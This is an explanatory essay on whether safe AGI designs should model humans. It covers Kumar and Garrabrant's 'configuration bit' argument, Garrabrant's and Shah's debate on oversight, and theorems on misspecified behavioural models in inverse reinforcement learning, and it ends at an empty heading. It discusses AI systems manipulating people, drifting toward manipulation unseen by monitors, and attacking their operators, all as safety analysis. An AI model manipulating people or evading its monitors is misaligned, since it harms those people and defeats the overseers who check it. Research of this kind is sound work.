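# Whether to model humans at all: an early choice in designing safe AGI

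## What a human model is, and which safety approaches depend on one

Anyone building a safe artificial general intelligence has to decide whether it should model humans. *Thoughts on Human Models*, published by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant in February 2019, argues that designers should make this decision early in a project, because they should either model humans very well or not at all.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. AGI safety researchers want such a system to do what people would want of it, but human values are very hard to write down. A machine needs a specification, which is a statement of its task precise enough for it to pursue, and nobody can supply one for most things people care about. Much safety research therefore has the system learn about human values from what people say, choose or approve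 of. Kumar and Garrabrant gave several reasons to be wary of this approach and asked for more work on designs that do without it. Both held posts at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Kumar was also a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind.

A human model, in the broad sense used here, is any part of an AI system that represents or predicts what people want, approve of, think or do. Designers may build it deliberately, or it may form unintentionally during training from traces of people in the system's surroundings, in which case it is called an implicit human model. For example, a chess program that searches for the strongest move has essentially no human model, but one that predicts which move an average club player will make does.

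### How information about people gets in

Those traces can come from the task, the training data or the feedback, and a designer can remove one of these sources while leaving another untouched.

Kumar and Garrabrant's running example is an AGI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. However it is trained, the AGI has to know something about when people travel and how far they will walk to a station. Information about humans can also enter less obviously, since even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it.

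Training data can also lead a system to model humans. A system that trains on human writing has to predict sentences, and predicting the next line of a quarrel partly means predicting the people who are quarrelling. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system would be much less likely to develop human models by default if it trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment (a world that a program builds by rule) than if it trained on human text and video.

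When training uses human feedback to push a system towards outputs that people score highly, the scores carry information about the scorers, including what they like and what they fail to notice.

A program that learns Go by playing against itself, scored by the rules of the game, learns almost nothing about people by any of these routes. A theorem prover that studies published proofs, while software checks its attempts, gets what it learns about people mainly from its data. A transit planner that trains in a simulated city and is rewarded for short journeys would still learn about passengers, because its task involves them.

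### Actual preferences, approval and Goodhart's law

A human model often predicts something slightly different from what its designers care about. Kumar and Garrabrant separate people's actual preferences, which are what they would want on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate things. The main example of such a procedure is approval, a judgement someone makes with limited time and information. A resident who looks over the transit plan for ten minutes and likes it has approved it. She may not know whether she would still want it after five years of commuting on it, which is a question about her actual preferences.

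The 2019 post treats human models as models of what people approve of. Its example is a highly accurate machine-learning model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes, which could predict every vote correctly without showing whether the voters had judged well. This treatment is a little too narrow, since the post's own definition also covers models of human thought and behaviour generally, and a model could in principle predict what people would conclude after long reflection. But training data record what people said and did, and hardly ever include such reflection, so approval is the more realistic reading for systems that anyone now knows how to train.

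The gap between the two matters because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once somebody optimises for it. A student who studies the material gets an exam mark that reflects her knowledge fairly well. If she studies past exam papers instead, her mark reflects her skill at passing that kind of exam, and the higher it climbs, the less safely her teacher can treat it as a measure of her knowledge, even if she never cheats. A system that trains against a model of human approval is in the same position as the student who studies past papers.

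### Mutual information

Two of Kumar and Garrabrant's worries rest on a quantity from information theory. They want low mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement that checks them, and also between what the system knows and what people prefer. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

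Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

If an official approves half of all transit plans, her verdict on the next plan has one bit of uncertainty before any other evidence comes in. If a system guesses her verdicts and is right half the time, its guesses provide no information about them, so the mutual information between guess and verdict is zero. If it is right 90% of the time, whichever way she decides, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If it is always right, the mutual information is one bit.

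Guesses that are always wrong also carry information about the answer, since an observer can reverse them. Mutual information measures how tightly two things depend on each other, whether or not they agree. A system could therefore have a lot of information about what people prefer and still act against those preferences. The 2019 post doesn't calculate mutual information or offer a way to measure it in a real AGI, so it uses the term informally for how much a system has learned about people.

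### Approaches with a human model built in

Kumar and Garrabrant name five lines of safety research that, as usually formulated, involve modelling humans. Four are specific proposals, and the fifth, value learning, is a general label for having a system infer what people value.

Iterated distillation and amplification, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed, begins with a person who answers questions with a model's help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the simplest version. A human $H$ with access to a model $M$ forms a combined system, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, and training makes $M$ imitate that system's answers. The person then works with the improved $M$, the pair can handle harder questions, and the cycle repeats. With infinite data, model size and training time, the process would arrive at what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans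 Consulting HCH"), a vast tree of people consulting one another. The whole of $M$ is a human model, because it predicts what a well-assisted person would answer.

In debate, two AI systems argue in natural language and a human judge evaluates the arguments. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, describes it as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The hope is that a capable opponent will expose false claims, so that a judge can reach sound verdicts on questions too hard to settle alone. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether debates favour the truth. The systems have a reason to model the human judge, since a debater that can predict what the judge will find convincing has an advantage whether or not its side is right.

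In recursive reward modelling, a proposal from DeepMind, a reward model learns to predict human ratings of an agent's behaviour, which makes it a very clear example of a human model. The agent is trained to score well with the reward model. People have to recognise good behaviour but need not demonstrate it, which Hubinger considers a large practical advantage. To rate behaviour that they could not rate unaided, users get help from an agent trained in an earlier round, which makes the scheme recursive. Hubinger therefore treats it as a form of amplification in which reward modelling replaces imitation. Users may also give feedback on how the agent reached its result, although this is difficult when nobody can interpret the agent's workings.

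Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats a person and a machine as partners with a shared goal that only the person knows. The machine learns about the goal from what the person does. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the person prefers tea to coffee, and assumes that people pick the drink they prefer nine times in ten. When the person picks tea, that probability rises to 90%. The nine-in-ten assumption is a human model. If the person picked tea only because the coffee had run out, the machine has drawn a false conclusion even though its calculation was correct.

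All this holds for the usual formulations, but Kumar and Garrabrant note that some of the technical results might carry over to a setting without human models if a purely algorithmic source replaced the human feedback. For instance, a proof checker could judge a debate about a theorem. But researchers devised debate and amplification largely for questions that no such algorithm can judge.

### Approaches that do not rely on one

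Their list of work outside human modelling is more mixed:

- Safely interruptible agents, which do not learn to resist or to seek interruption by their operators.
- Impact measures, which penalise an agent for side effects that its task did not call for.
- Systems with clear formal specifications, among them some versions of "tool AI", software that a person uses for set tasks and that pursues no aims of its own.
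- Some versions of "oracle AI", which only answers questions.
- Boxing or containment, which restricts the channels between a system and the outside world.

None of these needs a representation of what people want in order to work as its designers define it, but a system that uses the safeguard may model people anyway. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this for impact measures, which make the most sense for an agent acting directly in the real world. Such an agent probably has to model humans to get anything done.

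They also noted that proposals with a concrete next step, something to build or try, almost all assumed a human model. Work that avoided one tended to be theoretical, such as MIRI's own research on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. They wanted engineering work that also avoided human models.

### The discussion from Arbital to 2021

The idea is older than the 2019 post. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI on the reference site Arbital, describes a task-performing AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than a permitted class of models allows. The entry is undated, but LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates Arbital's alignment material to roughly 2015 to 2017. The restriction covers human minds, distant superintelligences and, in part, the AI's understanding of itself. Yudkowsky calls the approach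 "possibly a good idea" and a very severe restriction.

Kumar and Garrabrant's post of February 2019 turned the question into one about research priorities. In the Alignment Newsletter of April 2019, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah rejected the post's main thrust, though he did not dispute its reasoning. He argued that people want very specific behaviour from AI systems, so a useful system must take in a lot of information from people about what to do, and a system that understands all of that information has a human model, perhaps an implicit one. If he is right, avoiding human models largely means building a system that few people would use.

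In May 2020 Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, made the avoidance strategy more concrete by proposing STEM AI, a system trained only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems. Garrabrant and Shah discussed the disagreement in a conversation published in August 2021.

### How developers train the leading systems now

Information about people enters today's leading systems by all three routes. Developers first train a large network to predict text, much of it written by people. They then refine the network in post-training, partly by using human ratings, commonly through a reward model like the one in DeepMind's proposal. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Many of the tasks that users bring to the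 finished system concern other people.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brought together evidence on general-purpose AI, with contributions from over 100 experts. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the findings, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, and the greatest progress has been in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation. Software can often mark a system's answers in mathematics and programming. To the extent that such marking replaces human ratings, less information about people enters through feedback. But the network has already learned from human text before post-training begins, so a developer who wanted a system without human models would have to change that earlier stage.

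## Why the choice is said to be all or nothing, and early

A developer who starts from human text gets some kind of human model without ever having decided to build one. The argument that Kumar and Garrabrant gave for making the decision on purpose, and early, has three steps:

1. If human modelling is a good idea, designers should do it very well.
2. If it is a bad idea, they should not do it at all.
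3. So whether to model humans is a "configuration bit", which designers should probably set early, while they are still working out their approach.

A configuration bit is a setting with only two values, which an engineer fixes on a chip before any program runs on it. The argument leaves open which value is right, because its case against human models is not meant to be decisive and other considerations might justify promoting them despite the risks.

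### The missing premise

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. A modest human model might be safer than either no model or an excellent one, in which case designers should aim for a modest one.

To rule out a middling human model, the argument needs another premise: that such a model is worse than either having none or having a very good one. (Strictly, it only has to be worse than the better of those two options.) *Thoughts on Human Models* doesn't state this premise or defend it directly.

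It is also unclear what counts as middling, because a human model can be inaccurate, or accurate but narrow. Suppose an AI transit planner predicts exactly how far residents will walk to a station but models nothing else about them. Doing human modelling "very well" refers to its accuracy, while "not at all" refers to its amount, so the argument doesn't clearly apply to this planner.

### A toy calculation

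Suppose that a system with a better model of humans is more likely to manipulate people but less likely to cause serious damage by misreading what they intended. The percentages in the table below are made up, and they include two alternative guesses for the partial model.

| Human model | Manipulation | Misread intentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Partial, first guess | 10% | 8% | 18% |
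| Partial, second guess | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Very good | 12% | 1% | 13% |

On the first guess, a partial model is the worst choice, and a team that has one could reduce its risk by moving toward either a full model or none. Those two options are only one point apart, so a small change in the numbers could reverse their order while the partial model stayed worst. It makes sense to call the choice a configuration bit when the partial model is the worst option.

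On the second guess the partial model is the best choice, and a team that insisted on one of the extremes would be adding to its risk. (The totals treat the two risks as if they never occurred together. Treating them as independent changes each total by less than one percentage point and leaves the order the same.)

The two guesses differ in when the harms and benefits come. On the first guess, going from no model to a partial one adds eight points of manipulation risk and removes only two points of misreading risk. Most of the benefit comes later, when the partial model becomes a very good one. On the second guess, the partial model removes five points of misreading risk and adds two points of manipulation risk, and improving it further adds more risk than it removes.

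More generally, let $x$ be the quality of the human model, $M(x)$ the risk of manipulation and $R(x)$ the risk of misread intentions. The total is

$$T(x) = M(x) + R(x)$$

If the graph of $T$ is shaped like an arch, its lowest point is always at one of the ends, but if it is shaped like a bowl, the lowest point can be in between. So the all-or-nothing conclusion depends on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured for an AGI.

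There are reasons to expect either shape. Goodhart's law is one reason to expect an arch. A system that optimises hard against its human model will tend to find the cases where the model is wrong, so a model that is right about most cases may give much less protection than its accuracy suggests. How much less is partly an empirical question.

*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related argument about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. It accepts that alignment need not be perfect, and that a designer who really understood the system could in principle leave some tolerance for error. But it argues that "partial alignment" would probably still be catastrophic, because an AI could behave well 95% of the time now and still bring about a terrible future. This only weakly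 supports the missing premise. A system could predict people perfectly and have no inclination to do what they want, so partial alignment is a danger at every level of human modelling.

An older argument suggests that modeling humans partially is worse than either extreme, at least for the very worst outcomes. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that designers should keep an AGI far away from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. A system with a complete description of human values also has the information to work out what people would hate most, so he advised against making early systems infer human values in general.

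But he thought this objection might not apply to a system that learned from coarse human labels, if the labellers gave death and everything worse the same "bad" label. Such a system would know roughly what to avoid without knowing which outcomes were worst. If Yudkowsky is right, a partial model of humans can be quite useful, and the gravest danger arises only when the model is nearly complete. His argument leaves out ordinary manipulation, though, which may need much less knowledge of people.

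### What a late decision costs

Even if a middle course is the worst option, the claim that designers should decide early needs a separate argument. *Thoughts on Human Models* says little about this, but the reasons are fairly easy to reconstruct, because much of a project's later work depends on the choice.

Suppose two teams each want an AI system to design better transistors. One team rules out human models. It trains its system in a physics simulator and scores each design by its simulated speed and power use. The team needs safety methods that work without a human judge in training, such as containment. It monitors the system and stops it if the system starts reasoning about people.

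The other team accepts human models. It trains its system on research papers and engineers' notes, and has engineers rate the designs. It can use debate or recursive reward modelling as its safety method. But its monitors have to let the system reason about people while catching any attempt to manipulate them.

If the team that used human text changes its mind after a year, it will have to replace nearly all of what it has built. It can stop collecting ratings at once, but the network has already learned about the people who wrote the papers and rated the designs. That knowledge is probably hard to remove, because the network learned about transistors and engineers from the same text. It would be safest to train a new network from scratch. A team short of money or racing competitors may well keep the old network and call the result good enough, which would leave it with the partial model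 that the argument warns against.

Changing course late is much easier for a team that started without human data. It can add human text and ratings to its system, although it will still need a new safety method and new monitors. A team that is unsure could therefore start without human data and keep both options open, as long as it can accept the delay and get useful work from the system in the meantime.

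If the risk curve is an arch, a team that adds human data a little at a time will pass through the period of highest risk on its way to a very good model. This may be harmless while the system is weak or well contained, but it would be a bad way to change a powerful system already in use.

Timing also matters for research. Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that someone might eventually build a highly capable system that doesn't model humans. If every available safety method relied on human feedback, the system's developers would have to teach it about people to make it safe. The alternatives they had in mind included ways to prevent specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while missing its point) without relying on human judgement.

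### What an overseer can tell apart

Garrabrant later decided the post had left out its strongest argument. When he discussed human models with Shah in February 2021, he said his main reason for avoiding them was oversight, meaning people's ability to inspect a system's internal workings and tell whether it is doing what they intended.

He thinks it is very hard to draw a line between good and bad behaviour in general. But designers may only need a line that excludes all dangerous behaviour and allows enough useful behaviour. It doesn't matter very much if the line also excludes some harmless behaviour.

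An advanced system might think about physics, think honestly about people, or think about how to manipulate people. An overseer who bans all thinking about people only has to recognise when the system has stopped thinking about physics. Allowing honest thinking about people would require the overseer to distinguish it from thinking about how to manipulate them, which Garrabrant expects to be far harder.

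For example, suppose an AI system that plans transit predicts that residents near the river will object to an elevated track. It could use this prediction to find a route they would prefer, or to write a proposal that mentions the track only in an appendix. An overseer who finds the prediction inside the system therefore learns very little about how the system is using it. But if a system built to design transistors makes the same prediction, something has clearly gone wrong.

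Garrabrant guessed that after perhaps 20 years of serious work, overseers might be able to tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about humans. He saw no hope that they could tell whether a system was trying to manipulate a human or legitimately carrying out a scheme like iterated amplification. He called his view of oversight very pessimistic, and he offered no experiments to support these personal judgements.

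If he is right, his argument provides much of the support that the missing premise needs. The simple monitoring rule stops working as soon as designers permit any substantial reasoning about people, because overseers then have to make the distinction they can't make. The risk of manipulation would rise steeply at first and more slowly afterwards, as in the first guess in the toy table.

### Two senses of "close"

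The conversation also clarified Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 claim that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Design space is the set of all systems that designers might build, with similar designs near each other. They meant that a system with accurate models of people is only a small change away from one that uses those models to manipulate them.

Garrabrant distinguished two meanings of "close". One is that a system that models humans might easily drift into manipulating them, through a bug or further training. The other is that an overseer might be unable to tell modelling from manipulation, even if one rarely turns into the other. A system might also drift easily into manipulation that an overseer could readily detect.

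Garrabrant thinks modelling and manipulation are close in both senses, but his later argument rests on the overseer's problem. The two problems have different remedies. Careful engineering and testing could make drift less likely without helping an overseer see it, while better tools for inspecting a system would help the overseer even if drift stayed common.

He also thought drift was more likely when the task itself involved people than when people only supplied the feedback. He was less sure whether this made much difference to an overseer, and at one point questioned whether he believed what he had just said.

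### Where the line would have to go

The oversight argument also has gaps. Overseers would need a way to detect thinking about people, and Garrabrant admitted that nobody has defined exactly what they should measure. He suggested something like mutual information, but didn't think mutual information itself was the right test.

A ban on thinking about humans might also be too narrow. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a system could reason about agents in general (anything that pursues goals) and attack whoever was running it, without learning that they were human. Garrabrant agreed such reasoning was already frightening, though less so than reasoning about humans. Shah thought such a ban should probably cover reasoning about agents in general too.

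That would shrink the permitted area, possibly too much. Garrabrant didn't know whether a system could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents. He said that if it couldn't, a lot of plans would be doomed.

The argument also slightly weakens the case for deciding early. A monitoring rule about what a system thinks could in principle apply to a network that knows a great deal about people but doesn't use this knowledge when it designs transistors, so its developers could adopt the rule after training. But they would be relying entirely on their detector, whereas a system that had never learned about people would have to do so before it could plan to manipulate them.

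### Shah's scale

Shah agreed that oversight is harder when a system's intended behaviour is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic than Garrabrant about how well oversight could work. He also disliked the idea that a system either models humans or doesn't, and proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much it models them.

His main claim was that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task, and much less on where its feedback comes from. A system that designs transistors would be near the bottom even if people gave it feedback, because it would mostly learn about transistors, or perhaps about how people think about transistors. A system for sales and marketing would be near the top. He conceded during the conversation that feedback on a system's reasoning could considerably increase how much a physics system learns about people.

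Shah also doubted that any useful system could be at zero, since it might at least learn something useful from the fact that humans had decided to build it. In his comments on the 2019 post, he had described information about what people want in bits, each of which halves the range of behaviours a system might adopt. Ten bits would leave about one behaviour in a thousand. A general preference for low-impact plans supplies only a few bits, while a detailed personal assistant needs many. On this view, "no human model" is a low position on the scale.

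I'd be wrong to treat the scale as a complete answer to the configuration bit, though.

A property that varies by degree can still have a threshold, as temperature does at water's boiling point. If overseers can cope with a system at level 2 but not with one at level 4, designers still face a choice between two kinds of system, those below the threshold and those above it. Nobody currently knows where that threshold is.

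Shah's claim about tasks changes what designers have to decide early. If the task largely determines how much an AI models humans, a company that chooses to work on transistors instead of advertising has already made most of that decision. Shah favoured steering AI towards fields like physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing, but he saw this as mostly separate from technical safety research.

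However, he compared tasks with feedback and left out training data. If a developer builds a system for designing transistors from a network trained on text, the network already contains information about people, and the task may determine only how much of it the system uses. For such systems, the choice of data probably matters at least as much as the choice of task.

### Separate choices for separate systems

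A project can make this choice separately for each system it builds. It could use a system without human models to design transistors and another, with a good human model, to answer customers' questions. This avoids much of the dilemma if the two systems are really separate. If both start from the same text-trained network, or if the customer system rates the transistor designs, information about people will reach the transistor system.

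A more ambitious arrangement would divide one job between two systems. The first would talk to a city's residents, work out what they want from their trains and turn this into a formal specification. The second, which had no information about people beyond the numbers in the specification, would search for the best network of lines.

According to Kumar and Garrabrant, a strict view against human modelling would require either humans or systems that don't model humans to turn useful tasks into specifications. The arrangement above breaks this condition because the system that talks to residents has a human model, and it could mislead them about what they had asked for. But that system may not need to be very capable, and a weak system with a human model is less worrying than a powerful one. Dividing the work this way could therefore still reduce the overall risk, as long as people can check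 the specification themselves.

Separate choices are harder to make for parts of the same network. Training adjusts all the parts together, and a part meant to handle only physics can come to rely on what another part has learned about people. An overseer would have to check what passes between them, and would again face the problem of telling permitted thinking from forbidden thinking.

Some designs aim for a limited human model anyway. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie is one, and a reader of Garrabrant and Shah's conversation suggested another, with unlimited skill at physical tasks and the social understanding of a five-year-old. Both deliberately put a system in the middle of Shah's scale, which would be reasonable if risk were lowest there. But their designers would have to know how much understanding of people is enough for manipulation, and many five-year-olds can already lie convincingly.

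## How accurate a human model must be

Kumar and Garrabrant advise modelling humans very well or not at all, but their advice doesn't specify how accurate a good enough model would be. Researchers have studied this most precisely in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system observes what someone does and infers what they want, represented as a reward function that gives each outcome a number. To infer the reward function from behaviour, the system needs a behavioural model, a kind of human model that consists of an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they want. One example is the earlier assumption that people pick the drink they prefer nine times in ten.

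### From choices to preferences

A very common behavioural model is Boltzmann rationality, which treats people as choosing better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta\, r(a))$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward of the action and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better option. If $\beta$ is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best option. When actions have later consequences, researchers replace $r(a)$ with the total reward she can expect if she acts well afterwards, and rewards count for less the later they come.

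Suppose a commuter can take the tram or the bus, and she takes the tram on 73% of mornings. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{tram})}{P(\text{bus})} = \beta\,\big(r(\text{tram}) - r(\text{bus})\big)$$

The left side is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. A system that assumes $\beta = 1$ therefore infers that the tram is worth about 1 more to her than the bus.

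If her true $\beta$ is 0.5, the gap is really about 2. The system has underestimated how much she likes the tram, but it still has the order right. A wrong $\beta$ multiplies every gap by the same positive number, so it can't reverse a preference. (This holds only if $\beta$ is the same for all her choices. Someone who chooses flats carefully and lunches carelessly could appear to care too little about lunch.)

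A habit is more dangerous. If she takes the tram partly because she always has, the habit might add 1.5 to the tram's pull, regardless of its value to her. The true gap is then $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so she would be better off on the bus.

| Assumption | Inferred gap | Better option for her |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$, no habit | 1 | Tram |
| $\beta = 0.5$, no habit | 2 | Tram |
| $\beta = 1$, habit worth 1.5 | −0.5 | Bus |

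All three rows predict that she takes the tram 73% of the time. Another thousand mornings of data would let the system estimate that percentage more precisely but wouldn't help it choose between the rows.

The habit matters less when her preference looks stronger. If she took the tram 95% of the time, the left side of the equation would be about 2.9, and subtracting 1.5 would still leave the tram ahead. So a crude model can be good enough when someone picks one option far more often than the other, but it can mislead when the choice is close.

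### Why behaviour doesn't settle the matter

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a system can't learn about habits and other biases from the same data without further assumptions, however much data it has.

In this setup, the observer has a big advantage because it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. It has to split this behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns what the person wants into what she does, biases included. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if applying $p$ to $R$ produces it.

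Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. They proved it in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. This planner seems contrived, and scientists normally rule out contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. So Armstrong and Mindermann added a preference for simplicity, and measured the complexity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

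This doesn't help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Three of them are:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner just outputs her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly irrational.

The proof relies on the fact that any compatible pair already contains the person's behaviour, since a very short program can apply the planner to the reward function and print the result. From there, another short program can build any of the three absurd explanations. None of them can therefore be much more complex than the simplest explanation of all. (The proof assumes a programming language in which these few operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation happened to be the shortest.)

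The same method gives a more worrying result if we start with a sensible explanation of the commuter, with the right preferences and biases, and reverse both. In the new explanation, she hates everything she actually loves, and pursues her goals so badly that she gets the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel, so the new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and it is only slightly longer. Simplicity is therefore not enough for a system to determine whether to give people what they want or the opposite.

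Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe, and that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. The result about reversed preferences doesn't depend on this conjecture.

People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as a mistake. A designer can build such assumptions into a system, for example that people who burn their hands on a stove didn't want to.

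Asking the commuter what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and the system still needs an assumption about when people know and say what they want. That assumption may be good, but it has to come from outside the data, so a developer can't make a human model good enough just by collecting more data.

### Which errors are harmless

Any behavioural model a designer chooses will be wrong in some respects. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. Their analysis covers environments with finitely many situations and actions and assumes unlimited data, so any remaining mistakes come from the model.

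They used two standards for success. The weaker one requires that the best course of action under the inferred reward function also be the best under the true one. The stricter one requires both functions to rank every possible course of action in the same order. The stricter standard matters when the best course isn't available. If a city can't afford the tram that residents like most, a planner needs to know which of the other options they prefer.

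The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard as long as, in every situation, the person is more likely to take the best action than any other. How often she makes each kind of mistake doesn't matter. The theorem also requires her to take every action at least occasionally, though this probably matters little in practice. The model meets the stricter standard only if nothing except its value of $\beta$ is wrong. A model that assumes people always choose optimally must be exactly right to meet either standard.

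The proofs rely on the fact that a system looks for a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its behavioural model were right. An error in the model is therefore harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for someone with equivalent preferences. The commuter with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a gap of 2 passes this test because she behaves like someone with a $\beta$ of 1 and a gap of 1, who also prefers the tram. The commuter with the habit fails even the weaker standard because she usually takes the tram when the bus would be better for her.

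This makes the Boltzmann model look fairly forgiving, at least by the weaker standard. But the guarantee fails when people make the same mistake most of the time, as they often do. Many people, for instance, save too little every month.

### Small errors in theory

A designer who can't remove every error from the human model wants assurance that a small error in it will cause only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains one theorem against this claim and one that supports it.

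Hong and colleagues describe the reward function with unknown numbers $\theta$, such as the value of reaching a goal. The system picks the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most likely under its human model. They measure the error in that model with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

The negative theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any nonzero error the designer allows, however small, and any data the system has, there is a possible human who differs from the model by less than that error but whose true $\theta$ is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two values of $\theta$ is more than half the largest that the range of $\theta$ allows.

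The proof starts with the assumed model and a true $\theta$ far from the one the system will infer. It then changes the model so that a person with the true $\theta$ becomes much more likely to take actions within a tiny interval around each action in the data. The intervals can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. But the data consist entirely of actions inside these intervals, so they are the best possible evidence for the true $\theta$, which the system doesn't choose.

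Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and they're right about the construction itself, because no real bias is tailored to the particular actions someone recorded.

Their positive theorem is more useful. If $\theta^*$ is the true value and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then on average over possible datasets

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{(average KL divergence)}$$

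The average is over the situations the person actually gets into. The theorem assumes that a single $\theta$ fits the data best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that a graph of the log-probability of an action against $\theta$ is always shaped like a dome with at least a certain curvature, $c$. The proof is essentially that a dome has one peak, and a small change in the data can't move that peak very far if the dome is sharply curved.

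If $c$ is 2 and the divergence is 0.01, for example, the mean squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about 0.1 in $\theta$. To reduce that error tenfold, a designer would have to reduce the divergence a hundredfold.

The theorem measures the model's error by comparing the model's predictions with the person's behavior at her true reward, which nobody knows. In the commuter's case, a system that ignores her habit would predict, given her true preferences, that she takes the tram 38% of the time, but she actually takes it 73% of the time. This error doesn't show up in the fit, because the system adjusts the inferred reward until its prediction matches her behavior. A good fit to the data is therefore poor evidence that the theorem's bound is small.

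The dome assumption can also fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best when the unknown reward is low or high, but not in between. They warn that someone who relied on the bound when its conditions didn't hold could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

### Errors that no amount of care removes

In a later, more pessimistic analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) objected that the distance between two sets of reward numbers is a poor measure of how much they disagree. Doubling every reward moves the numbers a long way but changes no preference, while two reward functions with tiny numbers can be very close together and imply opposite preferences. They instead used a measure based on how the functions rank courses of action, which is 0 for the same ranking,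 1 for the opposite ranking and about 0.5 for functions that are almost unrelated.

By this measure, no continuous behavioural model guarantees a small error in the inferred reward, even if the person's behaviour differs only slightly from the model's predictions. A model is continuous if a small change in what someone wants makes only a small change in what she does, as in the Boltzmann model.

Suppose one person takes the tram 50.1% of the time and another takes it 49.9% of the time. Their behaviour is almost the same, but their rankings are opposite, so a tiny modelling error can swap one ranking for the other. If both people are almost indifferent, the mistake does them very little harm, and the measure exaggerates the problem. But a person who cares a lot and chooses carelessly also ends up near 50%, and for her the mistake could be serious.

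Skalse and Abate also looked at the discount rate, which is how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. If a system has this rate even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

Suppose the system assumes that a reward one step away is worth 0.9 of its full value to a person, and one possible reward function gives her 90 for entering a station and takes away 100 when she leaves on the next step. At a rate of 0.9 these cancel, so they have no effect on her behaviour and the system can't rule them out. If her true rate is 0.91, they add up to $90 - 91 = -1$. With rewards of 90,000 and 100,000, the total would be −1,000, which could easily outweigh everything else she cares about. However close the two rates are, a large enough pair of rewards makes the difference matter.

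A similar theorem covers errors about the outcomes of actions. Errors in human models are a practical problem, because estimates of how people discount the future vary a lot.

These results are compatible with the positive theorem. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, including very strange ones, so one bad case defeats it. Hong and colleagues exclude many bad cases by assumption. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer might avoid some of their negative results by ruling out strange reward functions in advance, as long as she doesn't rule out the true one. They also criticise the positive theorem's assumptions, because several reward functions usually fit the data equally well and nobody has shown that strong log-concavity is typical.

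The positive results can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues prove a bound on how much an error in the discount rate can change behaviour. With five possible actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound allows a KL divergence of up to 500. Even a divergence of 5 would usually be enormous for a choice among five actions, so the bound gives a designer no practical assurance in this case.

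### Small errors in experiments

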